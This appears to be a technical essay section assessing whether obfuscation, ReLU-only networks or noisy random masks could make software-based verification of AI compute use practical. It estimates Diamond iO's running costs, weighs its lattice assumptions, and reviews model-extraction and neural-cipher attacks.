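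The prover also has to know a in order to multiply, so a secret program can't simply be encoded bit by bit. Diamond iO first encrypts the program with fully homomorphic encryption and then encodes the encrypted bits, which the prover may see. The prover runs the homomorphic computation and the final decryption on the encodings. Each gate of the original program becomes many gates of homomorphic encryption, and each of those becomes arithmetic on large matrices.

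Diamond iO's main innovation is to insert the prover's input in a way that makes the secret depend on it. The verifier provides two matrices for each input position, one for 0 and one for 1, and the prover multiplies by whichever matches its bit. This avoids sending a separate encoding for each of the 2^L possible inputs, which would be infeasible. It also avoids using the same secret s for every input, which would be unsafe because a prover given encodings of 0 and 1 with the same s and B could subtract one from the other to get sG plus a small error, which reveals s. For four-bit inputs, eight matrices are enough to give each of the sixteen possible inputs a different secret.

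These products replace the recursive encryption of the older method. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) compares the computation needed for this stage with that needed for decryption. The ratio grows at least as fast as L⁵ in the older method but shrinks as 1/L² in the new one. The revised version of June 2026 estimates that the stage is now at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster and takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total time to run an obfuscated program.

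That percentage also shows how slow the rest is. Even if the matrix products took only a single operation, the whole run would take more than 10³³ operations, or over 300 billion years at the note's figure of 10¹⁴ per second for an H100. The products actually take many operations, so the run would take even longer. Buterin describes Diamond iO's running time as "planetary" and that of the older schemes as galactic, and thinks a few more optimisations might make Diamond iO usable for some purposes. The paper's own estimates suggest that those optimisations would have to make it very much faster.

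Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, aim for something weaker than full iO: an obfuscated program substantially smaller than the table of all its outputs. Combined with LWE, this is enough to construct full iO. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, in *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, avoid lattices and make many small random changes to a circuit without altering what it computes. The resulting circuit could run much faster, but its security is less certain. *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* is a first-hand account of defeating one implementation.

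### What the newest implementation measures

The newest measurements come from Machina iO's partial implementation of Diamond iO. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter for a podcast interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a circuit with a four-bit input can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB program. It doesn't report how long the program takes to run or the security level.

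A circuit with four input bits has only sixteen possible inputs, so a table of sixteen outputs can replace it. Such a table is perfectly secure iO, because two programs that compute the same function have the same table. With one bit of output, it would fit in two bytes. Tables become impractical for longer inputs, since a table for 64-bit inputs would have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries. The note's obfuscated step needs at least 128 input bits because it takes a 16-byte block of encrypted memory, and the security checks described earlier would add many more.

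The implementation also leaves out most of the difficult work. According to Suegami's slides from mid-2025, it supports only linear operations in the homomorphic part, encrypts a fixed key where the full scheme would encrypt the whole circuit, omits the hashing needed to cover general programs, and uses parameters that may be too optimistic for security. The team had also found that the pseudorandom function it first used could not be proved secure. The implementation fully covers only input insertion, which, by the 2026 estimate, accounts for a negligible share of the running time. So the six hours and 50 GB are best read as a lower bound on the cost of the complete scheme.

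In *MachinaIO*, the team's project proposal, Sora and Enrico say that the code supports only a few input bits and that the security proof requires some parameters to grow on the order of 2^L for an L-bit input. They plan to ignore this requirement until they develop a production system, arguing that smaller parameters do not automatically make the scheme vulnerable to a real attack.

In its roadmap *Machina iO*, PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that houses the team, scheduled obfuscation of programs with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026 and called it the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". That version lists the project as 10% complete. In another version, which lists it as 20% complete, PSE would also accept a concrete estimate of the hardware and time required. Neither version records a result.

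### The cost of one token

Suppose an obfuscated step takes one millisecond and performs one operation of the agreed computation. Generating a token would then take 1.4 × 10⁸ seconds, or 4.4 years. The note's limit for the single-user case is 42 milliseconds, twice the plain running time, so the prover would exceed it by a factor of 3.3 billion. To meet the limit, each step would have to take 0.3 picoseconds.

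A millisecond per run is an optimistic guess. Without a measured running time, we can still estimate a minimum from the size of Machina iO's program, which is 50 GB. The prover must read at least half of it, or 25 GB, on every run, because it uses one of two matrices for each input bit, plus the parts of the program that don't depend on the input. At 3,000 GB/s this takes about 8 milliseconds, which comes to 37 years per token. Running many steps together would let the prover share each read among them, as a server does with Llama's weights, but would not reduce the arithmetic. The program would also leave too little room on the GPU for the model's 70 GB.

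The closest measurement to a running time is a 2017 benchmark that Sora and Enrico quote for one component, the evaluation of gates on encodings. Evaluating a seven-layer tree of NAND gates with 128 input bits took 643 milliseconds. An obfuscated step would need more work, because it has to decrypt a block, compute on it and encrypt the result, all inside a further layer of homomorphic encryption. Even at 643 milliseconds per step, a token would take about 2,900 years, about two trillion times the limit.

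An obvious response is to do more in each step. If the time per step stayed the same, larger blocks of work would help enormously:

| Operations per step | Steps per token | Time per token at 1 ms per step | Time per token at 643 ms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.4 years | 2,900 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 39 hours | 2.9 years |
| 1 million | 140,000 | 2.3 minutes | 25 hours |
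| 1 billion | 140 | 0.14 seconds | 90 seconds |

The prover could meet the limit at one millisecond with steps of 3.3 billion operations each, but at 643 milliseconds even a single step would take too long.

But the time per step would not stay the same, because the prover works through the obfuscated circuit gate by gate. In the same benchmark, a larger tree with 1,024 input bits and ten layers took 9,411 milliseconds. It has eight times as many gates as the smaller tree but took almost fifteen times as long, so the time per gate rose from about 5 to 9 milliseconds. This would be expected if deeper circuits need larger matrices. Larger blocks spread the fixed work of a step, such as inserting the input and checking signatures, over more gates, but they also make each gate slower.

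A rough estimate that ignores step boundaries gives a similar answer. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total takes around 300 gates, or 1.5 seconds at 5 milliseconds per gate. A token needs 7 × 10¹⁰ of these operations, which would take about 3,300 years. Sora and Enrico argue that GPUs could speed up the underlying arithmetic a great deal. But even a thousandfold speedup would leave more than three years per token, not counting the homomorphic layer.

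The second stage of the 2013 candidate is a better way to reduce the number of obfuscated steps. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) proposes a single small obfuscated program that could serve any application. The main computation would run under homomorphic encryption, and the obfuscated program would check a succinct proof of that computation and decrypt the answer. For Llama, the prover might then need to run the obfuscated program only once per token, so the time for that run would no longer be multiplied by 10¹¹.

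But the obfuscated program would have to read the proof. Suegami and Bottazzi estimate that suitable lattice-based proofs exceed 10 KB, or 80,000 bits, while their implementation accepts only a handful of bits. They also list several components that nobody has yet built in practical form, including the circuit that checks the proof. The prover would still have to run Llama under homomorphic encryption and prove that it did. Solberg's proofs cover only unencrypted inference, and they already take longer than the note allows.

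Buterin is more hopeful about the long run. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that he compares iO today to succinct proofs around 2010, before years of work made them practical. He expects researchers and AI tools to reduce the overhead by further orders of magnitude. That may well happen, but a treaty verifier would need a reduction of at least nine orders of magnitude, even on the one-millisecond assumption.

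### How secure the assumptions are

The security of the more efficient constructions is also less well supported. Communications of the ACM describes the assumptions behind the 2020 construction as extensively studied, and says that breaking one would be a major surprise. Their one known weakness is that a large quantum computer could break the bilinear maps. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) give this as a reason to look for constructions based on lattices.

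Diamond iO depends on LWE and on two newer assumptions. One is evasive LWE, which concerns the matrices the verifier gives the prover. Each matrix K solves BK = P, where B and P are public. A prover with a noisy version of SB, where S is secret, can multiply it by K to get a noisy version of SP. Evasive LWE is the assumption that K has essentially no other use, so if noisy versions of SB and SP would look random together, then the noisy SB still looks random to someone who also has K.

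In 2025, several groups found cases in which this is false. The cases concern "private-coin" versions of the assumption, in which the attacker does not see the random choices used to generate S and P. Diamond iO needs a version of this kind. Zero Knowledge's further reading list includes *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE* and *Evasive LWE: Attacks, Variants & Obfustopia*. Some of the attacks apply to how the functional encryption scheme that inspired Diamond iO generates its matrices. Suegami replies that rounding intermediate results, or fixing an honestly designed pseudorandom function in advance, prevents these attacks.

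So the assumption is false in general, and Diamond iO's security depends on it holding in this particular case. The June 2026 revision still relies on private-coin evasive LWE, as well as all-product LWE, which the team invented for this scheme. All-product LWE is roughly the assumption that the encodings for all 2^L inputs jointly look random, even though their secrets are products of the same few matrices. The revision explains why a 2019 attack on related constructions does not apply. Suegami has asked whether all-product LWE follows from a more familiar assumption, but the question is still open.

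Two events in late 2026 bear on all of these assumptions. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. 3-SAT is the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in n. The new algorithms take time 2^o(n), which means the exponent grows more slowly than n.

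The refutation does not by itself break iO. Security proofs for iO typically assume that attacks take time at least 2^(n^ε), where n is now the length of a secret and ε is a fixed, possibly small, positive number. This is a much weaker requirement than exponential time. For example, an algorithm that takes time 2^(n/log n) would refute the hypothesis, but with n at one million it would still take about 2^50,000 steps, while an assumption with ε = ½ requires only 2^1,000.

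The connection is closest for the pseudorandom generators in the 2020 construction. Each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed, so finding the seed is much like solving 3-SAT, and the refutation implies an attack in time 2^o(n). The assumption can still hold despite an attack that fast, but designers might need longer seeds, which would add further computation. The effect on LPN and LWE is less direct. Writing either as a 3-SAT problem introduces many more variables than the secret has, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm may be no better than existing attacks. New ideas in the algorithm could still lead to better attacks on any of these problems.

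The other event is the December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they found, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public. Because they have restricted access to the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the weaknesses affect lattices, bilinear maps or LPN. The June 2026 revision of Diamond iO predates both events, and no published source settles what either one means for iO. Until one does, there is more reason to doubt all-product LWE, which few people have tried to break, than assumptions that have withstood decades of attempts.

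## Whether matrix products and ReLUs are easier to obfuscate

The note suggests that an obfuscator limited to matrix multiplications and ReLUs might be more practical than a general one. Both operations are simple, but so are logic gates, and every program reduces to those. The restriction would help only if matrix products and ReLUs could not express some programs, but they can express all of them.

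### Building any circuit from ReLUs

For bits x and y, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it is an AND gate. NOT is 1 − x, which needs no ReLU. Any circuit can be built from AND and NOT gates, and a ReLU network can copy such a circuit with at most one ReLU per gate. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk on running ciphers inside neural networks, Shamir also gives XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

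This also works for integers. For an integer z, the difference ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 when z is zero or more and 0 when z is negative. This difference is a threshold gate, which tests whether a sum has reached some level.

Threshold gates make it easy to add binary numbers. In each column, let s be the sum of the two digits and the carry from the column to the right. The new carry is c = ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), and the output digit is s − 2c. For example, adding 3 and 1, written 11 and 01, gives s = 2 in the right column, so the carry is 1 − 0 = 1 and the digit is 0. In the left column, s = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the carry is again 1 and the digit 0. The result is 100, which is 4. Each column takes two ReLUs, so a network with 128 ReLUs can add two 64-bit numbers.

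Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, prove that networks and circuits can be converted into each other with only polynomial growth in size. To turn a network into a circuit, they round each input to k bits. The circuit's output then differs from the network's by at most L/2^k, where L limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. A language model reads tokens from a finite list, so its inputs need no rounding. They conclude that iO for circuits can also be used to obfuscate neural networks.

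Conversely, someone with an obfuscator for all ReLU networks could obfuscate any circuit by first rewriting it as a network with the gates above. This works if the obfuscated network accepts only bits, or if extra layers control what it does with other numbers. Otherwise, two networks that agree on bits may differ on other inputs, and iO guarantees nothing about programs that ever give different outputs. For example, x and ReLU(2x − 1) agree when x is 0 or 1, but at 0.5 the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.

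Rewriting a circuit as a ReLU network adds so little computation that a large speedup for obfuscating ReLU networks would speed up general obfuscation by nearly as much. A specialised obfuscator could still save some time, because a ReLU network works on whole numbers while a circuit works on bits. The earlier estimate used 300 gates for each 8-bit multiplication and addition. If a specialised obfuscator could handle that pair of operations in the time needed for a single gate, the estimate would fall from 3,300 years per token to 11 years, still far above the limit of 42 milliseconds.

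### Why limiting the depth does not help

Neural networks have a fixed number of layers, but obfuscating only shallow ones is probably not much easier than obfuscating programs in general. Several bootstrapping theorems show how to turn an obfuscator for shallow programs into one for all programs. The second stage of the 2013 candidate, described earlier, does this with homomorphic encryption.

*Bootstrapping Obfuscators via Fast Pseudorandom Functions* (Applebaum, 2014) does the same without homomorphic encryption. Its main tool is a randomised encoding, which replaces a function's output with random-looking data that reveals the output and nothing else. For example, to reveal the last digit of 3 + 4 without revealing the 3 or the 4, pick a random digit such as 8 and publish two digits. The first is 1, the last digit of 3 + 8. The second is 6, which is 4 − 8 with 10 added to make it positive.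 They add up to 7, but either one alone is a random digit. Each published digit also depends on only one of the two secrets, so it is simpler to compute than the sum. Garbled circuits do this for any efficiently computable function.

The random digits must be new for every input and hidden from the user, or the user can recover the original program. Applebaum generates them from the input with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The obfuscator then has to protect only the encoding and the pseudorandom function, and a public decoder recovers the program's output from the encoded result.

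The method works for any class of programs that can compute a pseudorandom function and meets a few mild conditions. Under a standard assumption, such as the hardness of factoring, one such class is TC0, the class of circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size made of AND, OR and majority gates with any number of inputs. ReLU networks of fixed depth can compute everything in TC0, because a threshold gate takes only two ReLUs. So once the permitted depth is enough for a pseudorandom function, obfuscating networks of that depth is as hard as obfuscating general programs. Networks with only one or two layers of ReLUs might still be easier to obfuscate.

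Applebaum's proof concerns virtual black-box obfuscation in idealised models, where everyone can reach certain hidden values only through a trusted black box. He leaves open whether it also works for iO. The approach based on homomorphic encryption does, but the circuits it has to obfuscate may have depth that grows with the logarithm of their size. Under further assumptions, it is enough to obfuscate a special class of polynomials in which each term multiplies only a fixed number of inputs.

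Barak, Goldreich and colleagues show in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, the full version of their 2001 paper) that, without an idealised model, virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible even for TC0. They see "not much hope" in avoiding this result by restricting the complexity of the programs. Their counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, so a class too weak to contain it is also too weak for much of cryptography.

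Weaker classes of functions contain nothing worth hiding. For instance, if each output bit depends on only a few input bits, anyone can work out the whole function by trying inputs. Llama is not in that class, since a single neuron in its feed-forward block takes 8,192 numbers as input.

These theorems apply to an obfuscator that must handle every program in a class. The note's scheme needs to obfuscate only one program, with a different secret key each time, so an obfuscator designed for that program might still require less computation.

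### The secret permutation inside the step

The program to be obfuscated is more complicated than a step of a neural network. In *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, it maps x to π(U(π⁻¹(x))), where U is the step and π is the secret permutation that encrypts memory. The obfuscator has to hide all three parts together, because a prover that could see where π⁻¹ ends and U begins could read the decrypted memory there. Restricting U to matrix products and ReLUs doesn't simplify π.

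Suppose π is AES, a standard cipher that works on 16-byte blocks. AES repeatedly replaces bytes using a fixed table called the S-box. Shamir builds the S-box from 1,024 ReLUs, 128 for each output bit. AES with a 128-bit key uses the table 160 times per block, so decrypting a block and encrypting it again takes about 330,000 ReLUs for the S-boxes alone. If the block holds sixteen one-byte numbers and U applies ReLU to each, U takes only sixteen ReLUs. A better design could reduce the cipher's size, but the cipher would probably still be much larger than U.

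Barak and colleagues describe, as a possible use of obfuscation, a program almost the same as the simplest step here. It decrypts two bits, applies a logic gate and encrypts the result. Anyone with an obfuscated copy could run any circuit on encrypted bits, which is fully homomorphic encryption. A single ReLU is enough for the AND gate, so an obfuscator that handled only such small steps, with some random padding in each block, would already provide fully homomorphic encryption. Cryptographers have since built fully homomorphic encryption without obfuscation, so such an obfuscator may be possible, but it would probably take a lot of computation.

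The verifier could replace π with something much simpler, such as multiplication by a secret matrix A. The program would then be a small ReLU network, A·ReLU(A⁻¹x). But multiplying zeros by a matrix gives zeros, so the blank memory would still be easy to compress. The prover could also learn about A by running the program on inputs of its choice.

### Linear and quadratic functions

Queries reveal a linear function completely. For example, the two-neuron layer from the first section has weights 2 and −1 for the first neuron and 1 and −4 for the second. It gives (2, 1) on the input (1, 0) and (−1, −4) on (0, 1), so two queries reveal all four weights. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the prover needs 8,192 queries to learn the 67 million weights.

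Asghar, Galbraith and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Special-purpose Program Obfuscation*, conclude that it makes no sense to obfuscate functions that anyone can learn from queries. Such functions count as trivially easy to obfuscate under the definitions of iO and virtual black-box obfuscation, but obfuscation cannot keep them secret from someone who can query them. Another of their examples, which resembles a neuron, is a program that reports whether x is less than a secret number C. The user can find C by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 32 queries if C has 32 bits.

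Linear functions are useful when the secret is the data, as in the functional encryption described earlier, where a key for f reveals only f(x) from an encryption of x. A toy version for linear functions works modulo 100. Adding the secret numbers 58 and 71 to (3, 1) encrypts it as (61, 72). The key for the first neuron is 2·58 − 71 = 45. Its holder computes 2·61 − 72 = 50 and subtracts 45 to get 5, the neuron's value before the ReLU.

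The toy version is safe for only one message. Practical schemes use the same algebra but put the numbers in exponents, where they are hard to recover, so the same secret numbers can encrypt many messages. Decryption produces a power of a public number g, such as g⁵, and the key holder tries small exponents until one matches.

Functional encryption also exists for quadratic functions, which multiply two hidden values, and it is feasible though slower. The bilinear maps described earlier allow exactly one such multiplication. Functional encryption for degree three, where a function multiplies three hidden values, is much harder to build. Combined with other cryptographic assumptions, a degree-three scheme would be enough to build iO if it met certain conditions, mainly that its encryptions are much shorter than the list of results they can produce. The 2020 construction of iO needs only degree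 two in its secret values because it also uses LPN.

ReLU networks can exceed degree three in two layers. For bits x and y, ReLU(x + y − 1) equals xy, which has degree two. A second layer of such gates reaches degree four, and ten layers reach degree 1,024.

Functional encryption would not fit the note's scheme well even for a single linear layer. It gives the prover the result unencrypted, but the step has to return encrypted memory, so f would have to encrypt its own output, which would raise its degree far above two. Also, with exponents on a typical elliptic curve, each one-byte number becomes about 32 bytes when encrypted, while the note allows memory use only to double.

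### Programs with one small secret

Special-purpose obfuscation protects a particular secret in a particular kind of program. The standard example is a password check, which stores a hash of the password, hashes whatever the user types and compares the two. Someone who reads the program finds only the hash. The password stays secret only if it is too long to find by trying every possibility.

Cryptographers have extended this to "compute-and-compare" programs, which reveal a message if f(x) equals a secret value y. Assuming LWE is hard and y is hard to predict, they can hide f, y and the message. These programs are easier to protect because someone without a matching input sees only a refusal. The note's step is different because an honest prover must get a useful result from it every time. The signature check in the repaired version resembles a password check, but the prover passes it at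 every step.

Asghar and colleagues propose a definition of security that might suit the scheme better than iO. The developer names an asset, such as a password or key, and the obfuscator succeeds if no efficient attacker can extract it from the program. This requirement is weaker than virtual black-box obfuscation, and the proof that virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible in general doesn't apply to it. For the note's scheme, the obvious asset is the key of π. Protecting the key would not be enough, though, because a prover that could recognise encrypted zeros could compress the memory without it.

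The closest existing research is white-box cryptography, which Asghar and colleagues describe as obfuscating a cipher to hide its key. Its record is not encouraging, since attackers have broken the best-known white-box versions of AES.

The scheme also resembles the mostly public programs that Jain and colleagues studied in 2025, with Llama's weights as the public part. The size of the obfuscated secret part does not depend on the size of the public part. In many cases, the whole obfuscated program is less than twice the size of the original, which earlier methods could not achieve. The note's limit on memory is also a factor of two.

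The saving is in size, but the scheme's main problem is running time. Jain and colleagues allow running time to grow polynomially, and they mention a concurrent project that focuses on speed for programs with a large public database. Their construction starts from an existing iO scheme for circuits, so it inherits that scheme's overhead. Leaving the weights outside the obfuscation also weakens exclusivity, for the reason given earlier.

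Their strongest version, which covers every pair of equivalent programs, needs one more ingredient. One option is a form of witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a given puzzle can open it. The locked message would have to stay short however long the puzzle and its solution are. Nobody knows how to build such a scheme from standard assumptions. A lattice-based candidate exists, but its security proof relies on evasive LWE, an assumption that is false in general.

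### What queries reveal about a ReLU network

Even perfect obfuscation lets the prover run the program on any input. For a ReLU network, this can be enough to recover the weights.

A ReLU network's output is linear in its inputs except at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. For example, a network with inputs a and b might output ReLU(2a − b) + 2·ReLU(a − 4b). With b fixed at 1, the output is 0 until a reaches 0.5, then rises with slope 2, and from a = 4 with slope 4. The prover can measure how the slope along each input changes at a bend. At the first bend it changes by 2 along a and by −1 along b, which are the first neuron's weights. At the second bend the changes are 2 and −8, which are in the same ratio as the second neuron's weights, 1 and −4. The prover can't determine the scale of a neuron's weights, but it doesn't need to, because doubling them and halving the weight on the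 neuron's output leaves the network's output unchanged.

In deeper networks, the attacker recovers one layer at a time. The slopes reveal each neuron's weights only up to sign, so the attacker must find the signs separately. Errors also build up from layer to layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Deep*, report the first complete polynomial-time attack. It consistently recovers at least eight layers of networks trained on small images, whereas earlier attacks barely recovered three layers of networks of similar width.

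The attack is harder if the network reveals only its final choice, such as "dog" or "car". An attack from 2025 takes polynomial time in theory, but Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that one of its steps makes it extremely slow in practice. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute the polynomial running time itself in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They find that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, because the attacker has to see it switch off to recover its weights. As networks get deeper, such switches become rarer and the expected search grows exponentially. They propose recovering those weights from later layers instead.

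None of these attacks comes close to working on Llama. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the polynomial-time attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and work on relatively small or simple networks. They do not apply to the larger 16-bit image networks that the paper studies. At 8 bits, rounding would obscure the bends even more. Llama's own weights are public, so the attacks would matter only if the verifier hid a key or a secret matrix among them. In that case, the verifier would want a proof that the secret is safe, which the failure of current attacks does not provide.

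A more immediate problem with a cipher built from ReLUs is that the network accepts any number as input, although its designer intends the inputs to be bits. AES begins by combining each input bit x with a key bit k using XOR. Shamir's network computes this as ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x), which is the distance between x and k. Suppose the prover enters 0.1 for x and then −0.1. If k is 0, the distance is 0.1 both times, so the network's final output is the same. If k is 1, the distances are 0.9 and 1.1, and the outputs will usually differ. Two queries per bit therefore reveal all 128 bits of the first key that AES applies, which for AES-128 is the whole key. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Shamir's talk, reports that an attack with such inputs succeeded in every test on a network that computes all of AES-128.

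Forcing each input into the range from 0 to 1 does not keep the key secret. In Shamir's S-box, small changes to an input byte leave an output bit unchanged only if that bit is 0. Only one input byte, 01010010, makes all eight output bits 0. The prover tries different input bytes until small changes have no effect, and then knows that the byte it tried XOR the key byte is 01010010. Repeating this for all sixteen bytes again gives the whole key.

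Gerault and colleagues repair the network with a few extra layers. One layer rounds inputs below about a third to 0 and those above two thirds to 1. Other layers set the output to 0 if any input lies between a third and two thirds, and reduce it gradually as an input approaches that range. The output then depends only on what the cipher does with bits, so the prover learns nothing from other inputs that it could not learn from bits. The conversion from circuits to networks needed the same kind of control. The number of extra neurons is proportional to the number of inputs and outputs, and is small compared with the number needed for AES itself.

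Their security proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the repaired network fails to round to a bit, and used it to recover the key of the protected AES-128 network in 128 queries. Such a value exists in all four common floating-point formats they tested, from 16 to 64 bits, so higher precision does not prevent the attack. Limiting inputs to between 0 and 1 before the rounding layer does. It is still unknown whether the whole construction is secure with finite precision.

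An obfuscated logic circuit doesn't have this problem, since it accepts only bits. In this respect, restricting the scheme to ReLU networks makes it harder to secure.

### The parts of Llama outside the class

Llama, as Meta released it, is not a ReLU network. ReLU networks can approximate its other operations, so the question is how many ReLUs that takes.

A smooth curve can be replaced by straight pieces at a cost of about one ReLU each. Sixteen well-chosen pieces approximate the curve in SwiGLU to within about 0.01. Products take more work. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, then xy = u² − v², where u is half the size of x + y and v is half the size of x − y. To square a number u between 0 and 1, compute

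g₁ = 2u − 4·ReLU(u − ½)

then apply the same formula to g₁ to get g₂, and to g₂ to get g₃. The square is approximately u − g₁/4 − g₂/16 − g₃/64. For u = 0.3, the three values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, which gives 0.094 instead of 0.09. The error is never more than 1/256, and a whole product takes about ten ReLUs.

The following estimates are for one token with a context of 4,096 tokens:

| Part of Llama | Operations to replace per token | Approximate ReLUs needed |
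|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve in SwiGLU | 2.3 million curves | 37 million |
| Products in SwiGLU | 2.3 million products | 23 million |
| Normalisation | 1.3 million squares and 1.3 million products | 20 million |
| Exponentials in softmax | 21 million exponentials | 340 million |
| Products in attention | 5.4 billion products | 54 billion |

Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, also needs a division for each attention head. Normalisation needs a square root and a division. There are too few of these operations to change the totals much. Values that vary over a wide range would need more pieces than the table assumes. The result only approximates Llama, so the parties would have to make the approximate network the agreed program instead of Meta's.

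Attention products account for over 99% of the ReLUs. In plain Llama they add only about 8% to the arithmetic, but replacing them would take 54 billion ReLUs per token, compared with 70 billion multiplications by fixed weights.

Retraining could reduce the figures in the other rows. The developers could replace the curve in SwiGLU with a plain ReLU, and softmax with a ReLU followed by division by a fixed number. The model would need further training to recover its quality. Every 10 billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, which is about 490 days on one GPU at the note's rate of 10¹⁴ per second, or half a day on a thousand GPUs. It's unclear how many tokens would be enough. The parties would also have to permit a training run during a pause on training, though they could supervise it together.

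Retraining would not remove the attention products unless the developers also redesigned attention. The verifier could instead permit any product of two matrices, even when the prover computes both from the input. Attention's products would then need no ReLUs. But they would be quadratic rather than linear, and the methods that hide a linear layer with little computation require the verifier to know one of the two matrices in advance.

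## Hiding matrix products with random masks

An obfuscated step is slow because the prover has to run a program with a secret key inside it. For a matrix product, the verifier can keep the secret. Multiplying by a matrix is linear, so adding a mask to the input changes the output by an amount that doesn't depend on the input, and the verifier can subtract that amount. The difficulty is computing it with less arithmetic than the original product requires.

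### Masking the matrix and the vector

Suppose the verifier wants Av, where A is a matrix of weights and v is a list of inputs. Braverman and Newman (2025), in *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server*, begin with this template:

1. The verifier picks a random-looking matrix A′ once, and a new random-looking vector v′ for each input.
2. It sends A + A′ once and v + v′ each time.
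3. The prover returns the product (A + A′)(v + v′).
4. The verifier subtracts two corrections, Av′ and A′(v + v′), which leaves Av.

The two-neuron layer from the first section has weights (2, −1) and (1, −4) and input (3, 1). The verifier adds (5, 3) and (2, 6) to the rows of weights, and (10, 1) to the input. The prover multiplies the resulting rows, (7, 2) and (3, 2), by (13, 2) and returns (95, 43). The verifier then subtracts the corrections (19, 6) and (71, 38) to get the correct product, (5, −1).

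The verifier did eight multiplications for the corrections, while the product itself takes only four. If the weights are public and only the input needs a mask, the verifier can skip the second correction, but the first is still as much work as the original product, so ordinary random masks save the verifier nothing in either case.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) deals with this by computing the corrections in advance. Its trusted party is an enclave, an isolated part of the server's processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. While idle, the enclave generates masks and stores their corrections. When an input arrives, it masks the input, sends it to a faster untrusted GPU in the same machine and subtracts the stored correction from the result. It does the non-linear steps itself, which took about 1.5% of the computation in one image network. Throughput was 4 to 11 times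 higher than when the enclave did everything, not counting the preparation. Each mask can be used safely only once, because two inputs under the same mask reveal their difference. The enclave therefore still does one full product in advance for every product it outsources, so the method suits only servers with quiet periods.

Preparing a few base masks and combining them in new proportions each time would take less work, but it leaks information. Suppose the only base mask is (1, 2) and the verifier multiplies it by a secret 10, so that the input (3, 1) becomes (13, 21). The prover computes 2·13 − 21 = 5. The mask contributes 2·10 − 20 = 0, so the prover has learned that twice the first input minus the second is 5. Whenever there are fewer base masks than inputs, some combination like this cancels all the masks. Merbaum and colleagues report that one version of *Slalom at the Carnival*, a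 later system that derives new masks from reusable public structure, can leak linear information about the input.

### Adding noise to the masks

Braverman and Newman prevent the cancellation by adding noise. Their mask for a list of n inputs is

v′ = Lr + s

Here L is a public random matrix with n rows and n₁ columns, which are the base masks. The secret list r contains n₁ random numbers and is new each time. The noise s is also secret and new each time, and each of its entries is zero with probability 1 − μ and otherwise a random number. The correction is then

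Av′ = (AL)r + As

The product AL is the same for every input, so it has to be computed only once. Multiplying it by r takes little work because r is short, and multiplying A by s takes little work because most of s is zero. If A has m rows, the verifier does about

(m + n)n₁ + mnμ

multiplications, instead of mn for the product itself. The first term covers both Lr and (AL)r, and the second covers As.

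The security of the mask rests on LPN, which here means that someone who sees L and v′ cannot tell v′ from a list of uniformly random numbers. Braverman and Newman assume that when n₁ is a fixed fraction of n and μ is n^(ε−1) for some ε below 1, every attack takes time exponential in some power of n. Because this only describes what happens as n grows, safe values of n₁ and μ for a given network have to be worked out from known attacks.

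For a square matrix of width 8,192, such as the one at the end of Llama's attention step, the plain product takes 67 million multiplications. With n₁ = 512 and μ = 0.01, the verifier would do only 9.1 million, but the mask would be easy to break.

A good mask prevents a prover who has guessed v from confirming the guess. If the guess is right, subtracting it leaves v′, which gives the prover 8,192 equations in the 512 unknown entries of r. Noise spoils about 1% of the equations. The prover picks 512 of them, solves them, and checks whether the solution fits most of the rest. This works if none of the 512 is noisy, which has probability 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%, so the prover needs about 170 attempts. Each attempt takes about 45 million multiplications, so the whole attack takes about 8 milliseconds at the note's figure of 10¹² operations per second for a GPU's ordinary cores.

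More noise makes the attack much harder. At μ = 0.127, the chance that 512 equations are all free of noise is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The verifier's work rises to 17 million multiplications (8.4 million for the first term and 8.5 million for the second), a quarter of what the plain product takes. Other values of n₁ don't lower this total at the same level of security, because a smaller n₁ needs more noise and a larger one makes the first term bigger.

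The 2¹⁰⁰ figure applies only to this attack, and a better attack would lower it. No published source establishes how the cryptographic results of late 2026 affect LPN or the assumptions behind iO.

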